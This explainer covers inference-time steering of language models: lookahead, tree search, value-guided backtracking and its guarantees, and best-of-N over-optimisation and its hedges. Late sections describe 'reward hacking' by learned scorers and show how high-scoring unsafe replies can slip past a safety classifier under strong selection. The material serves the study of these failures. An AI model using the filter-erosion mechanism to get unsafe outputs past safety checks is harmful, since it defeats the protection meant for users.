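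In mathematics, too, a scorer can look accurate across a benchmark by recognising which problems are easy, even if it can't tell a good solution to a hard problem from a bad one. Tests of a scorer meant for search should therefore compare prefixes of solutions to the *same* problem.

### Looking ahead before choosing

Generating a little more text before deciding which particles to copy can give the filter better information. Giannone and colleagues extend each particle by one trial step, score the result, multiply the particle's copying weight by that score, and discard the trial step. Averaged over the five budgets, this raised the 1.7-billion-parameter generator's accuracy with entropic filtering from 20.8% to 23.0% on AIME 2025 and from 25.0% to 25.6% on AIME 2024. The standard filter scored 18.6% and 20.4%, respectively. The trial steps roughly double the generation work, so part of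 the gain may come from the extra computation.

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use lookahead to repair duplicates. After copying, the program proposes a new last block for each duplicated prefix with a low score. It samples two short continuations of the old version and two of the new one, then decides at random whether to switch, with a higher probability of switching when the new version's continuations look better. With 16 particles, this raised MATH500 accuracy from plain particle filtering's 71.0% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 75.6% to 78.2% for its mathematics-tuned version, and from 51.6% to 60.4% for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

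These comparisons fix the number of particles but not the number of tokens, and lookahead uses extra tokens to generate its continuations. In a test on 82 programming tasks that addresses this difference, plain particle filtering levelled off at about 73%, with no improvement beyond 16 particles, while the version with lookahead kept improving and reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per task. The scores came from running unit tests, which are far more reliable than a learned scorer, so the result shows what lookahead can do when scoring is this reliable.

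### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search takes lookahead further. It keeps every prefix it has tried in a tree, and can return to one it had neglected if the alternatives disappoint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each round into four phases:

1. **Selection.** Start at the prompt and follow the most promising branch at each point until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Generate new next steps from there.
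3. **Simulation.** Complete the solution and evaluate it. A value model can score the unfinished prefix instead, which saves the roll-out.
4. **Backpropagation.** Update the average value and the visit count of every prefix along the path.

A common selection rule chooses the step $a$ from prefix $s$ that has the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found through that step, $P$ is the generator's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for steps that have high probability under the generator but few visits.

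Suppose $c = 1$. Step A has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and eight visits, while step B has an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and one visit. The formula gives A about 0.77 and B 0.95, so the search tries B despite its lower average. If two more visits leave B's average at 0.5, its total falls to about 0.75, below A's 0.78, and the search goes back to A.

After a set number of rounds, the program chooses a step, often the one with the most visits, and continues from there. It discards the other branches only at that point. Like beam search, tree search is meant to find a single good output, and its visit counts are not a fair sample from any distribution.

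Tree search still depends on the values it gives to partial outputs, and the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls their design one of the most critical challenges in this kind of search. Code generators can get values by running tests, but in most other areas a learned scorer has to supply them. But the way a scorer is used also matters. In the PPO-MCTS experiments, the same value network worked far better with tree search than when it reweighted single tokens.

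Tree search takes much longer to run and is harder to speed up with parallel hardware. Beam search and particle filtering can extend all their prefixes in one batch, but each round of tree search uses the values and visit counts from the round before.

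## How small scoring errors grow with length, and how backtracking limits them

Tokenwise guidance uses the scorer at every token, so small scoring errors can occur thousands of times in a long output. Sometimes these errors cancel, but they can also add up until the steered distribution has almost nothing in common with the target, even though each score is nearly right. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with two small examples, then limit the damage with an algorithm that sometimes deletes tokens it has already generated.

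### A 10% error on one letter

Suppose a generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each with probability 1/3, and a string passes if it contains no *c*. Correct steering never writes *c* and writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the weights of *a* and *b* are in the ratio 1.1 to 1, and the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time.

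This hardly matters for a single letter. Over 400 letters, a correct sampler writes the letter "a" 200 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10, while the steered program averages about 209.5. Over 10,000 letters, the averages are 5,000 and 5,238, nearly five standard deviations apart, because the standard deviation is only 50. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.02 for one letter, 0.37 for 400 and 0.98 for 10,000, where 1 means no overlap. To limit the shift in the average to one standard deviation at 10,000 letters, the scoring error would have to be about 2%.

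All of these strings still pass, so the error distorts only the mix of outputs. The KL divergence from the target is about 0.0011 nats per letter, so the shortfall on the KL-penalised objective grows in proportion to length. Other errors can be much worse. If every score is within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, the general bound is at most $2\log\kappa$ nats per token, or 0.19 for a 10% error.

### A correct score that comes one step late

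In the other example, the generator writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and the temperature is one over the length. Under the tilted distribution, each digit is a 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer ignores the latest digit and returns the exact value of the prefix before it.

Tokenwise guidance has no effect here, even though every score is within a factor of 2 of the true value. The two candidates for the next digit share the same prefix, so they get the same score, and the program writes 1s only half the time. The score reflects whether a digit is good or bad only after the program has written it.

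Delays like this seem likely in practice, because a complete line of a solution is usually easier to judge than half of one.

### Scorers whose errors do not build up

Let $\hat W(s)$ be the scorer's estimate of the exponential value $W(s)$, or of the chance of success for pass-or-fail rewards. Call the scorer consistent if, at every unfinished prefix,

$$\hat W(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,\hat W(st)$$

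A consistent scorer is the exact value function of some reward, though that reward may be slightly wrong. Guiding with the scorer samples exactly from the tilted distribution for that reward. If its scores for finished outputs are within a factor of 1.1 of the truth, each output's probability is off by at most a factor of 1.21, whatever the output's length.

The scorer in the letter example fails this test. If a prefix ending in b has true value $v$, the scorer gives it $v$, but its scores after one more letter average $1.05v$. If the prefix ends in a, the scorer gives it $1.1v$, and the average is again $1.05v$. Each step adds a new discrepancy. Fitting a network to final labels does not ensure that its scores are consistent, unlike using the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities, which may be why that ratio works better for choosing single tokens.

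### An algorithm that can delete

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, value-guided sampling with backtracking (VGB), treats generation as a random walk on the tree of prefixes. From any prefix, the walk can move down to a longer one or back up to the one before it.

1. Start with the prompt alone.
2. At the current prefix $s$, give the deletion of its last piece the weight $\hat W(s)$, and give each possible next piece $t$ the weight $P(t \mid s)\,\hat W(st)$. At the bare prompt there is nothing to delete, and a finished output allows only deletion.
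3. With probability 1/2, stay put. Otherwise choose a move with probability proportional to its weight.
4. After a set number of moves, return the current text if it is finished. If not, start again.

A piece can be a token or a block. Leaving aside the moves that stay put, the chance of deletion is

$$\Pr(\text{delete}) = \frac{\hat W(s)}{\hat W(s) + \sum_t P(t\mid s)\,\hat W(st)}$$

If the program can compute the true final reward, it uses that instead of the learned score for finished outputs. The idle moves keep the length of the text from alternating between odd and even, which would prevent the walk from ever settling into a stable distribution.

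Suppose a prefix scores 0.4 and has two equally likely next tokens. One would raise the score to 0.6 and the other would lower it to 0.2. The weights are 0.4 for deletion, 0.3 for the better token and 0.1 for the worse one, so the program deletes half the time. If both tokens would instead lower the score to 0.1, it deletes 80% of the time. The drop is evidence that the prefix was worse than its score suggested. An earlier backtracking method by Botta and colleagues needed several hand-set parameters to decide when and how often to delete, but here the scores determine both.

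Backtracking lets a late score correct an earlier choice. In the delay example, the program still writes 0 and 1 equally often, but the scores of the next candidates then reflect the digit it wrote, and it deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time. In the letter example, the program writes "a" too often, but it also deletes "a" slightly more often than "b" (51.2% of the time versus 48.8%).

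### Why the finished outputs come out right

Multiplying the weight for adding $t$ by the generator's probability of the prefix $s$ gives $P(s)\,P(t\mid s)\,\hat W(st)$, which equals $P(st)\,\hat W(st)$. The reverse move, deleting $t$ from $st$, has weight $\hat W(st)$, and multiplying it by the generator's probability of $st$ gives the same result.

Each link in the tree therefore has one weight that applies in both directions. In the long run, a random walk of this kind spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished output $x$ has a single link, to the prefix one piece shorter. With the true final reward, that link's weight is $P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is the tilted distribution up to a constant. Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes change how long the walk spends in different parts of the tree, but not the ratio of the times it spends at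 any two finished outputs.

The construction generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to draw random solutions to a constraint problem using only rough estimates of how many solutions remained after each partial choice. When the generator is uniform and the reward is pass-or-fail, this count plays the role of a prefix's value.

### The guarantee and its cost

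The strongest theorem has two conditions. Every score for an unfinished prefix must be within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the program must know the final reward exactly. After roughly

$$H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\log(1/\delta)$$

moves, where $H$ is the number of pieces in an output and the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors, the finished outputs are within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target. The scorer's errors affect only the running time. A scorer that is off by up to a factor of 2 raises the bound sixteenfold, but the program can still get as close to the target as it likes.

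The square arises because the walk moves back and forth. With an exact scorer, the weights for adding a piece sum to the weight for deleting one, so the walk goes forwards and backwards equally often. Such a walk takes about $H^2$ moves to get $H$ steps from its start. It also spends only about one move in $2H$ at a finished output, so the program may need about $H$ runs before one ends there, for a total of about $H^3$ moves. Making the walk stay longer at finished outputs reduces this to $H^2$. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this type can't do better, although Golowich and colleagues prove that particle filtering needs only about $H$ rounds if it can extend many prefixes in parallel.

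For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, $H^2$ is 100 million moves, which is far too many to run. Dividing the trace into 20 blocks of 500 tokens reduces this to 400 moves. But each move requires sampling several candidate blocks, and with four candidates the program would generate as much text as 80 complete outputs. In theory, the method needs vastly less text than waiting for a rare success by chance, but its advantage over an ordinary best-of-N run is much smaller.

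A weaker theorem allows large errors on some prefixes and doesn't need the true final reward. It requires the averages of $\hat W/W$ and $W/\hat W$ over the prefixes of target outputs to each be at most $1+\varepsilon$ at every length. The number of moves grows with $H^5$, and the theorem guarantees only that VGB does not make typical target outputs too rare. Even with an exact scorer and 32 pieces, and excluding the worst 10% of target outputs, the bound allows an output to be about 15,000 times rarer than it should be. The bound is still useful because this factor grows in proportion to length rather than exponentially.

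### Which kinds of accuracy are enough

Both theorems limit errors as ratios, but training usually controls other measures of error, such as the average squared error on the generator's own outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that three more familiar conditions are not enough for any efficient algorithm to work.

Suppose only one secret string of 40 binary digits passes, and the scorer returns 0 for every prefix of up to 20 digits. The true chance of success from each of those prefixes is below one in a million, so the scorer's absolute error is tiny. But its scores don't help find the first 20 digits, and guessing them takes about a million attempts.

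A scorer can have small ratio errors on the generator's typical text and still be useless on prefixes that the generator almost never writes. If every good output starts with such a prefix, steering leads to text that the scorer judges badly.

Guided decoding can fail even when the average squared error in the soft value is small on both the generator's outputs and the target's. In the counterexample, the scores contain no information about a part of the tree that holds half of the target's probability. No amount of computation can make up for that without the true final reward.

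Adding a constant to every score can partly remedy absolute errors. For example, if a problem has an overall success rate of 5% and every score is within one percentage point of the truth, adding one point to every score makes the scorer satisfy the weaker theorem's condition with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. This requires the program to have a reasonable estimate of the problem's overall success rate, and the error must be small relative to that rate.

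The effect of scoring errors also depends on what the scorer estimates. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies programs that can resume generation from any earlier prefix, with VGB as a special case. It scores each prefix by the expected number of steps still needed to reach a correct output. The paper proves that if an adversary can change these scores by a small fixed percentage, any search may need exponentially many steps. Near the start of a long search, good and bad branches need almost the same number of further steps, so a small percentage error can hide the difference. The VGB guarantee tolerates errors of a factor of 2, but it applies to scores that estimate the chance of success. That chance is zero in a dead end, and a percentage error leaves it at zero.

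The least realistic assumption of the stronger theorem is that the scorer gives dead ends a score of exactly 0, which trained networks rarely do.

### What the experiments found

In the experiments, VGB stopped at the first finished output instead of after a set number of moves. This saves a lot of time but gives up the exact guarantee. For the letter example, the resulting bias is small, and it can be calculated by treating the tree as an electrical network. With an exact final check, the program writes "a" 51.2% of the time at the second-to-last position and 50.2% of the time with ten letters still to come, and the bias keeps shrinking at earlier positions. The total KL divergence stays below 0.001 nats at any length, which is less than tokenwise guidance accumulates with a single letter.

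In the letter task with trained scorers and strings of five to ten letters, VGB's outputs had a lower KL divergence from the target than tokenwise guidance's, and the gap widened with length. The number of moves VGB made grew roughly with the square of the length when the scorer had plenty of training data, and possibly much faster when it did not.

In another synthetic task, the scorer's delay in detecting errors arose naturally. The output came in segments of four or five digits, and the generator set the last digit of each segment to 1 if the earlier digits contained an odd number of 1s. An output passed only if every segment ended in 0. Small networks find it hard to learn whether a count is odd or even, so the scorer often recognised a bad segment only when its last digit appeared. With ten segments, a program that guesses on each segment and cannot backtrack passes once in 1,024 attempts.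 Once the scorer had learned to read the last digits, VGB found a passing output in less wall-clock time than tokenwise guidance with restarts, and its advantage grew with the number of segments.

The most informative test used a small language model trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets. Its training data was mostly square brackets, so it did badly at completing a prefix of 16 round brackets. Each method was used to generate 3,000 completions with a trained scorer and no access to the true rule. In the table, a step is one generated token for the first four methods and one move for VGB.

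| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Tokenwise guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8, every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, every 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Deletion raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2% with the same scorer and no loss of variety. Greedy selection was slightly more accurate and took about a third as many steps as plain VGB, but it kept producing the same few strings. It would be the better choice for someone who needs one valid string. The momentum version tracks whether it last added or deleted and tends to continue in that direction, which removes much of the back-and-forth. It looks like the best all-round method in this table.

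The scorer often detected mistakes soon after they happened. In a sample of tokenwise completions for one prefix, the first fatal error was usually at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 out of 17, and the average score dropped quickly afterwards. Backtracking can therefore help well before the end of a completion.

A further test on 12 difficult prefixes gave the methods the true rule for finished strings and measured where the opening brackets fell. VGB was closer to the correct distribution than tokenwise guidance for all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version was no better than tokenwise guidance on this measure, so it seems to trade accuracy for speed. Sampling complete strings until one passes gives exactly the right distribution, but it took 604 steps on average against 416 for VGB. For strings this short, with success rates of 1% to 10%, backtracking saved only about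 a third of the steps.

The results for Python were weaker. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list, and a program checked whether each finished test was valid. VGB came closer to the correct distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) against 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for tokenwise guidance. That difference is about twice its standard error. Tokenwise guidance was slightly better on the types of object in the lists, and VGB produced a slightly higher share of distinct tests (37.4% against 37.0%), but both differences were within the uncertainty.

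VGB's advantage over tokenwise guidance also depended on the scorer's features. In the main Python experiment, the scorer averaged the generator's internal representations of all the tokens so far, and VGB produced valid tests more often than tokenwise guidance when both used this scorer. The advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the latest token's representation.

VGB can also work without a trained scorer. In one test, the same Qwen model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". By itself, it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks every token containing an "e", which can force the model into an odd word or a misspelling such as "hamburgars". For VGB, the score was 0 for a prefix containing an "e" and otherwise $\alpha^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens left and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0.1 and 0.5. If a share $q$ of the generator's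 next-token probability is on allowed tokens, VGB deletes the last token with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+q)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 36% when $q$ is 0.9 and 91% when $q$ is 0.05. VGB therefore tends to backtrack when nearly every natural continuation contains an "e". GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent than those of the usual method across a broad range of $\alpha$, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability.

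### Repairing an early mistake

VGB can delete only the last piece, so correcting an error near the beginning means erasing everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for generators that can fill in missing tokens in any order. The new version can blank out any token and refill it, and it favours blanking tokens whose removal raises the score.

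They tested both versions on repairing faulty bracket strings. Deleting from the end succeeded 25.6% of the time and took 128 moves on average. Adding momentum raised the success rate to 80.9% and cut the average to 76 moves. The any-order version succeeded 99.4% of the time and averaged 30 moves. They chose the task to show this advantage. An ordinary autoregressive generator can't directly get the same improvement because it can't fill a gap in the middle of a text.

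Their tests of generation from scratch provide more evidence about backtracking in general. The molecule and DNA rows show how often an output scored above the 95th percentile of unsteered outputs.

| Task | Best-of-16 | Guidance, no deletion | Guidance with deletion | With deletion and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku grids solved | 99.3% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Drug-like molecules | 41.0% | 39.1% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
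| Active DNA sequences | 50.0% | 5.8% | 41.1% | 70.5% |
| Proteins holding a required shape | 73.7% | 15.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |

Deletion improved on guidance alone in every row, but guidance alone takes less computation because it makes only one pass. Without momentum, backtracking still did worse than best-of-16 on three of the four tasks. Jeon and colleagues prove that when the scorer is almost exact, momentum reduces the expected time to the first finished output from about the square of the output's length to its length.

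## Choosing the highest score too eagerly

The strongest guarantee for backtracking assumes that the true reward of a finished output is available. Usually it isn't, and a learned scorer is also used to choose the final output. More search can then make the output worse while its score keeps rising, a problem called over-optimisation. This is easiest to see in best-of-N, where the program only chooses among finished candidates.

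### The best of 100 noisy scores

Suppose the quality of a generator's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The program draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which is about 3.5 on average. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average, so the chosen output has an expected quality of about 1.8. The best of the 100 outputs has an expected quality of about 2.5.

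*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing the highest-scoring candidate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, N, but in this example quality grows just as fast, so more candidates always help.

Quality falls only if very high scores stop indicating quality. One possible cause is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. If an error ten times as large is only ten times as rare, for example, a score of 1,000 almost certainly belongs to an output of ordinary quality with an error near 1,000, because even a quality of 5 occurs only once in about 3.5 million outputs. As N grows, the expected quality of the chosen output rises at first and then falls back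 towards 0, the average for an unselected output.

A systematic error can lower it further. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a feature that the scorer badly overrates, so that output scores 10 although its quality is −1. The last column of the table shows the original example with this flaw added.

| Candidates | Highest score, no flaw | Best available quality, no flaw | Chosen quality, no flaw | Chosen quality, with flaw |
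|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 | −1.0 |

If a scorer overrates only 0.1% of outputs, an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the flaw. A set of 10 candidates will rarely include an overrated output, but a set of 10,000 almost always will, and the program will pick it.

Answer length could cause a flaw like this. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may have learned that longer is better without limit, and selection will then favour answers longer than any the scorer was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, think unfamiliar outputs of this kind explain most of the fall in quality they measured.

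### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and used the smaller models to choose among up to 60,000 candidates. The large model's rating of the chosen output rose and then fell, roughly as $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of training data (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). They trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of outputs, and selected from up to 8,192 candidates. Their stand-in judge had 70 billion parameters. The gain at the peak grew extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional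 to this quantity, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For the smallest scorer, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

The theory also suggests how strongly to select for high scores. The KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so in best-of-N, N can grow roughly in proportion to that number. But the theory treats the share of comparisons relevant to a given prompt as a known constant. In practice nobody knows this share, so the theory doesn't give developers a safe value of N.

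### Hedging with true rewards

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. So if moderate selection helps, and the very highest-scoring outputs are worse than the ones moderate selection returns, quality must rise and then fall.

They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that an output is good if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N returns a good output 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 1,000, so the success rate rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it. That is probably the usual pattern, but it is an extra assumption.

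To hedge, the program relies less on the single highest score. *Soft best-of-N* draws one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{score}}$. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which randomises the number of candidates instead. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one to get $N$, and runs best-of-N. If outputs are ranked by score from 0 to 1, the chance that the chosen output ranks below $u$ is the average of $u^N$, which equals $u\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$. The resulting distribution is very close to the one produced by tilting the generator by rank. At the same average rank, the KL divergences of the two methods differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore get nearly the optimal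 trade-off by setting only $\mu$.

Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses that setting. It takes a sample of outputs for which both the score and the true reward are known, converts the scores to ranks, and finds the point where stronger selection stops helping. For best-of-N, this is the N that solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

where $r(u)$ is the average true reward at rank $u$. For soft best-of-N, it is the $\lambda$ at which score and true reward are uncorrelated among the outputs that the method returns. Below that $\lambda$, a higher score still tends to mean a better output.

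In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved around 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They then trained 44-million-parameter scorers on labels from a larger reward model. Tuning again avoided the fall in quality, though with some scorers any selection reduced quality, so the best setting was $\lambda = 0$.

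HedgeTune needs true rewards, but only once, for calibration. In mathematics and programming, a developer can get them from known answers or tests. For helpfulness, the developer substitutes human ratings or an expensive judging model, and if the judge shares the scorer's mistakes, tuning will not remove them. Tuning also averages over the calibration prompts, so the resulting setting may be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

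### Pessimism and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the scorer's error on the chosen outputs without assuming how the errors are distributed. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 and let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as the generator does, so the mean squared error on chosen outputs is at most $N\varepsilon^2$ and the root-mean-square error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this limit is 0.5 at N = 100. At N = 400 it reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so it no longer constrains the error.

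If N is too small, however, the sample may contain no good candidate. Huang and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a term that scales roughly as coverage divided by N. They define coverage as the ratio of target to generator probability, averaged over the target's outputs. This average can be much smaller than the largest ratio. When outputs either pass or fail and a share $p$ of them pass, the average and largest ratios both equal $1/p$. For this case, *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses the fact that $\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ candidates include a good one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Beyond that number, extra candidates mainly give a flawed scorer more chances to make a mistake.

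Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. It multiplies the generator's probability of each output by

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the caution, and $\lambda$ is now a cutoff that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The program estimates the cutoff from N sampled outputs, then goes through candidates and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. Because the weight grows in a straight line, an overrated output gains far less than under exponential tilting. At $\beta = 0.1$, no output can become more than 11 times as likely, whereas tilting can multiply a probability by up to about 22,000.

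For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. The best $\beta$ is about $\varepsilon$ divided by the square root of coverage, but developers rarely know $\varepsilon$ or the coverage, especially for an individual prompt. In practice they have to try several values of $\beta$ on problems with known answers, so pessimism also requires some true rewards.

In the experiments, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini model wrote up to 8,192 solutions per problem. With a weak 1.4-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-N lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unsteered model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%, a difference within the noise. Pessimism had an advantage in this comparison because Huang and colleagues picked the best $\beta$ but did not tune N.

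Block returned to the question in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which acknowledges that well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in practice. The paper measures success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen output to an ordinary one, and the scorer's error by how often it misorders two ordinary outputs. On these measures, best-of-N with the right N is essentially optimal.

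A large N is still risky, though. A scorer that ranks the worst 1% of outputs above everything else, but is otherwise perfect, misorders only about 2% of pairs, yet best-of-500 with that scorer returns one of those outputs 99.3% of the time. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalises selection only for the probability it gives an output in excess of $M$ times the generator's own. They prove that its performance does not get worse as N grows if $M$ is well chosen, but choosing $M$ well again requires some knowledge of coverage.

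### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

The methods above treat outputs with the same score alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to detect which scores are unreliable. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical outputs. The network does this well for text like its training data and badly for unfamiliar text, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a text is. Their method, *caution*, subtracts a multiple of this error from the score and picks the output with the highest result.

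The network was trained only on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them not mathematical.

| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
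| MATH500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the fall and also raises the peak, which choosing a better N can't do. The curve with the penalty still drops 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as rising throughout.

Surprisingly, the penalty alone worked best on the two harder tests, where it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar output. Formatting may partly explain this. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. A network trained on typical answers could learn to detect a missing final line without any ability to do mathematics. The reward model's 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is so low that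 many of the chosen outputs may have had no answer in a form the grader could parse.

Of these remedies, caution has the easiest training data to collect, because its penalty can be trained on prompts and generated answers without true rewards. Choosing the penalty's strength still requires some labelled problems, although a fairly wide range of strengths worked on GSM8K. The penalty also uses familiarity as a stand-in for reliability, so it counts against unusual but excellent answers and can't catch mistakes that the reward model makes on ordinary text. Larger networks reproduced the representations more closely but gave slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they were too accurate on unfamiliar text.

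### Selecting behind a safety filter

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that choosing the highest-scoring candidate can undo part of the protection gained by first filtering out unsafe ones. A learned filter lets some unsafe outputs through, and if the reward model tends to score them highly, the program becomes more likely to choose one as N grows. Suppose 1% of the generator's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. The program then returns an unsafe output 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

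Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each of 714 harmful prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They filtered the replies with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and treated a separate classifier's labels as the ground truth for safety. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

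The replies and the filter were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the ranking. At N = 256, no safe reply passed the filter in 1.6% of cases. The other unsafe choices occurred because an unsafe reply outscored a safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. One therefore can't predict the whole system's safety from a filter's error rate without also knowing how the reward model ranks the unsafe replies that pass.

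Wachi and colleagues also adapt Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method to choose among replies that pass the filter. If a share $\kappa$ of those replies is unsafe, the chance of an unsafe choice is at most

$$\kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

where $C$ measures how far selection concentrates on some of the passing replies and equals 1 if it chooses among them at random. With $\kappa = 1\%$ and $C = 2$, the limit is about 11%, whatever the value of N. A developer can control $C$, but estimating $\kappa$ takes trustworthy safety labels for replies that the filter has accepted. The method also can't remove the unsafe replies. With Skywork it chose one 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-N did.

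### The same selection at every step

Blockwise guidance can over-optimise even though it compares only a few candidates at a time, because the candidates add up over many steps. If the scorer badly overrates one block in 1,000, a program that compares six blocks at each of 300 steps has about an 83% chance of meeting at least one overrated block. If it chooses one, that text stays in the prefix and affects everything that follows.

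Huang and colleagues' argument about probabilities supports the same conclusion. Choosing the best of six candidates makes a block up to six times as likely, so over eight blocks an output can become up to $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, times as likely. These are worst cases, but they show that using few candidates per step does not guarantee a small change in the probability of the whole output.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested repeated selection on a simulated robot. At each decision, the program sampled up to 75 short action sequences, scored them with a physics simulator, carried out five control steps of the highest-scoring one and planned again. They added errors to the scoring simulator and compared its scores with those of an accurate copy. In a task of placing a frying pan, raising the number of candidates from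 5 to 75 increased the average predicted reward from 0.12 to 0.20, but the true reward fell from just above zero to just below it.

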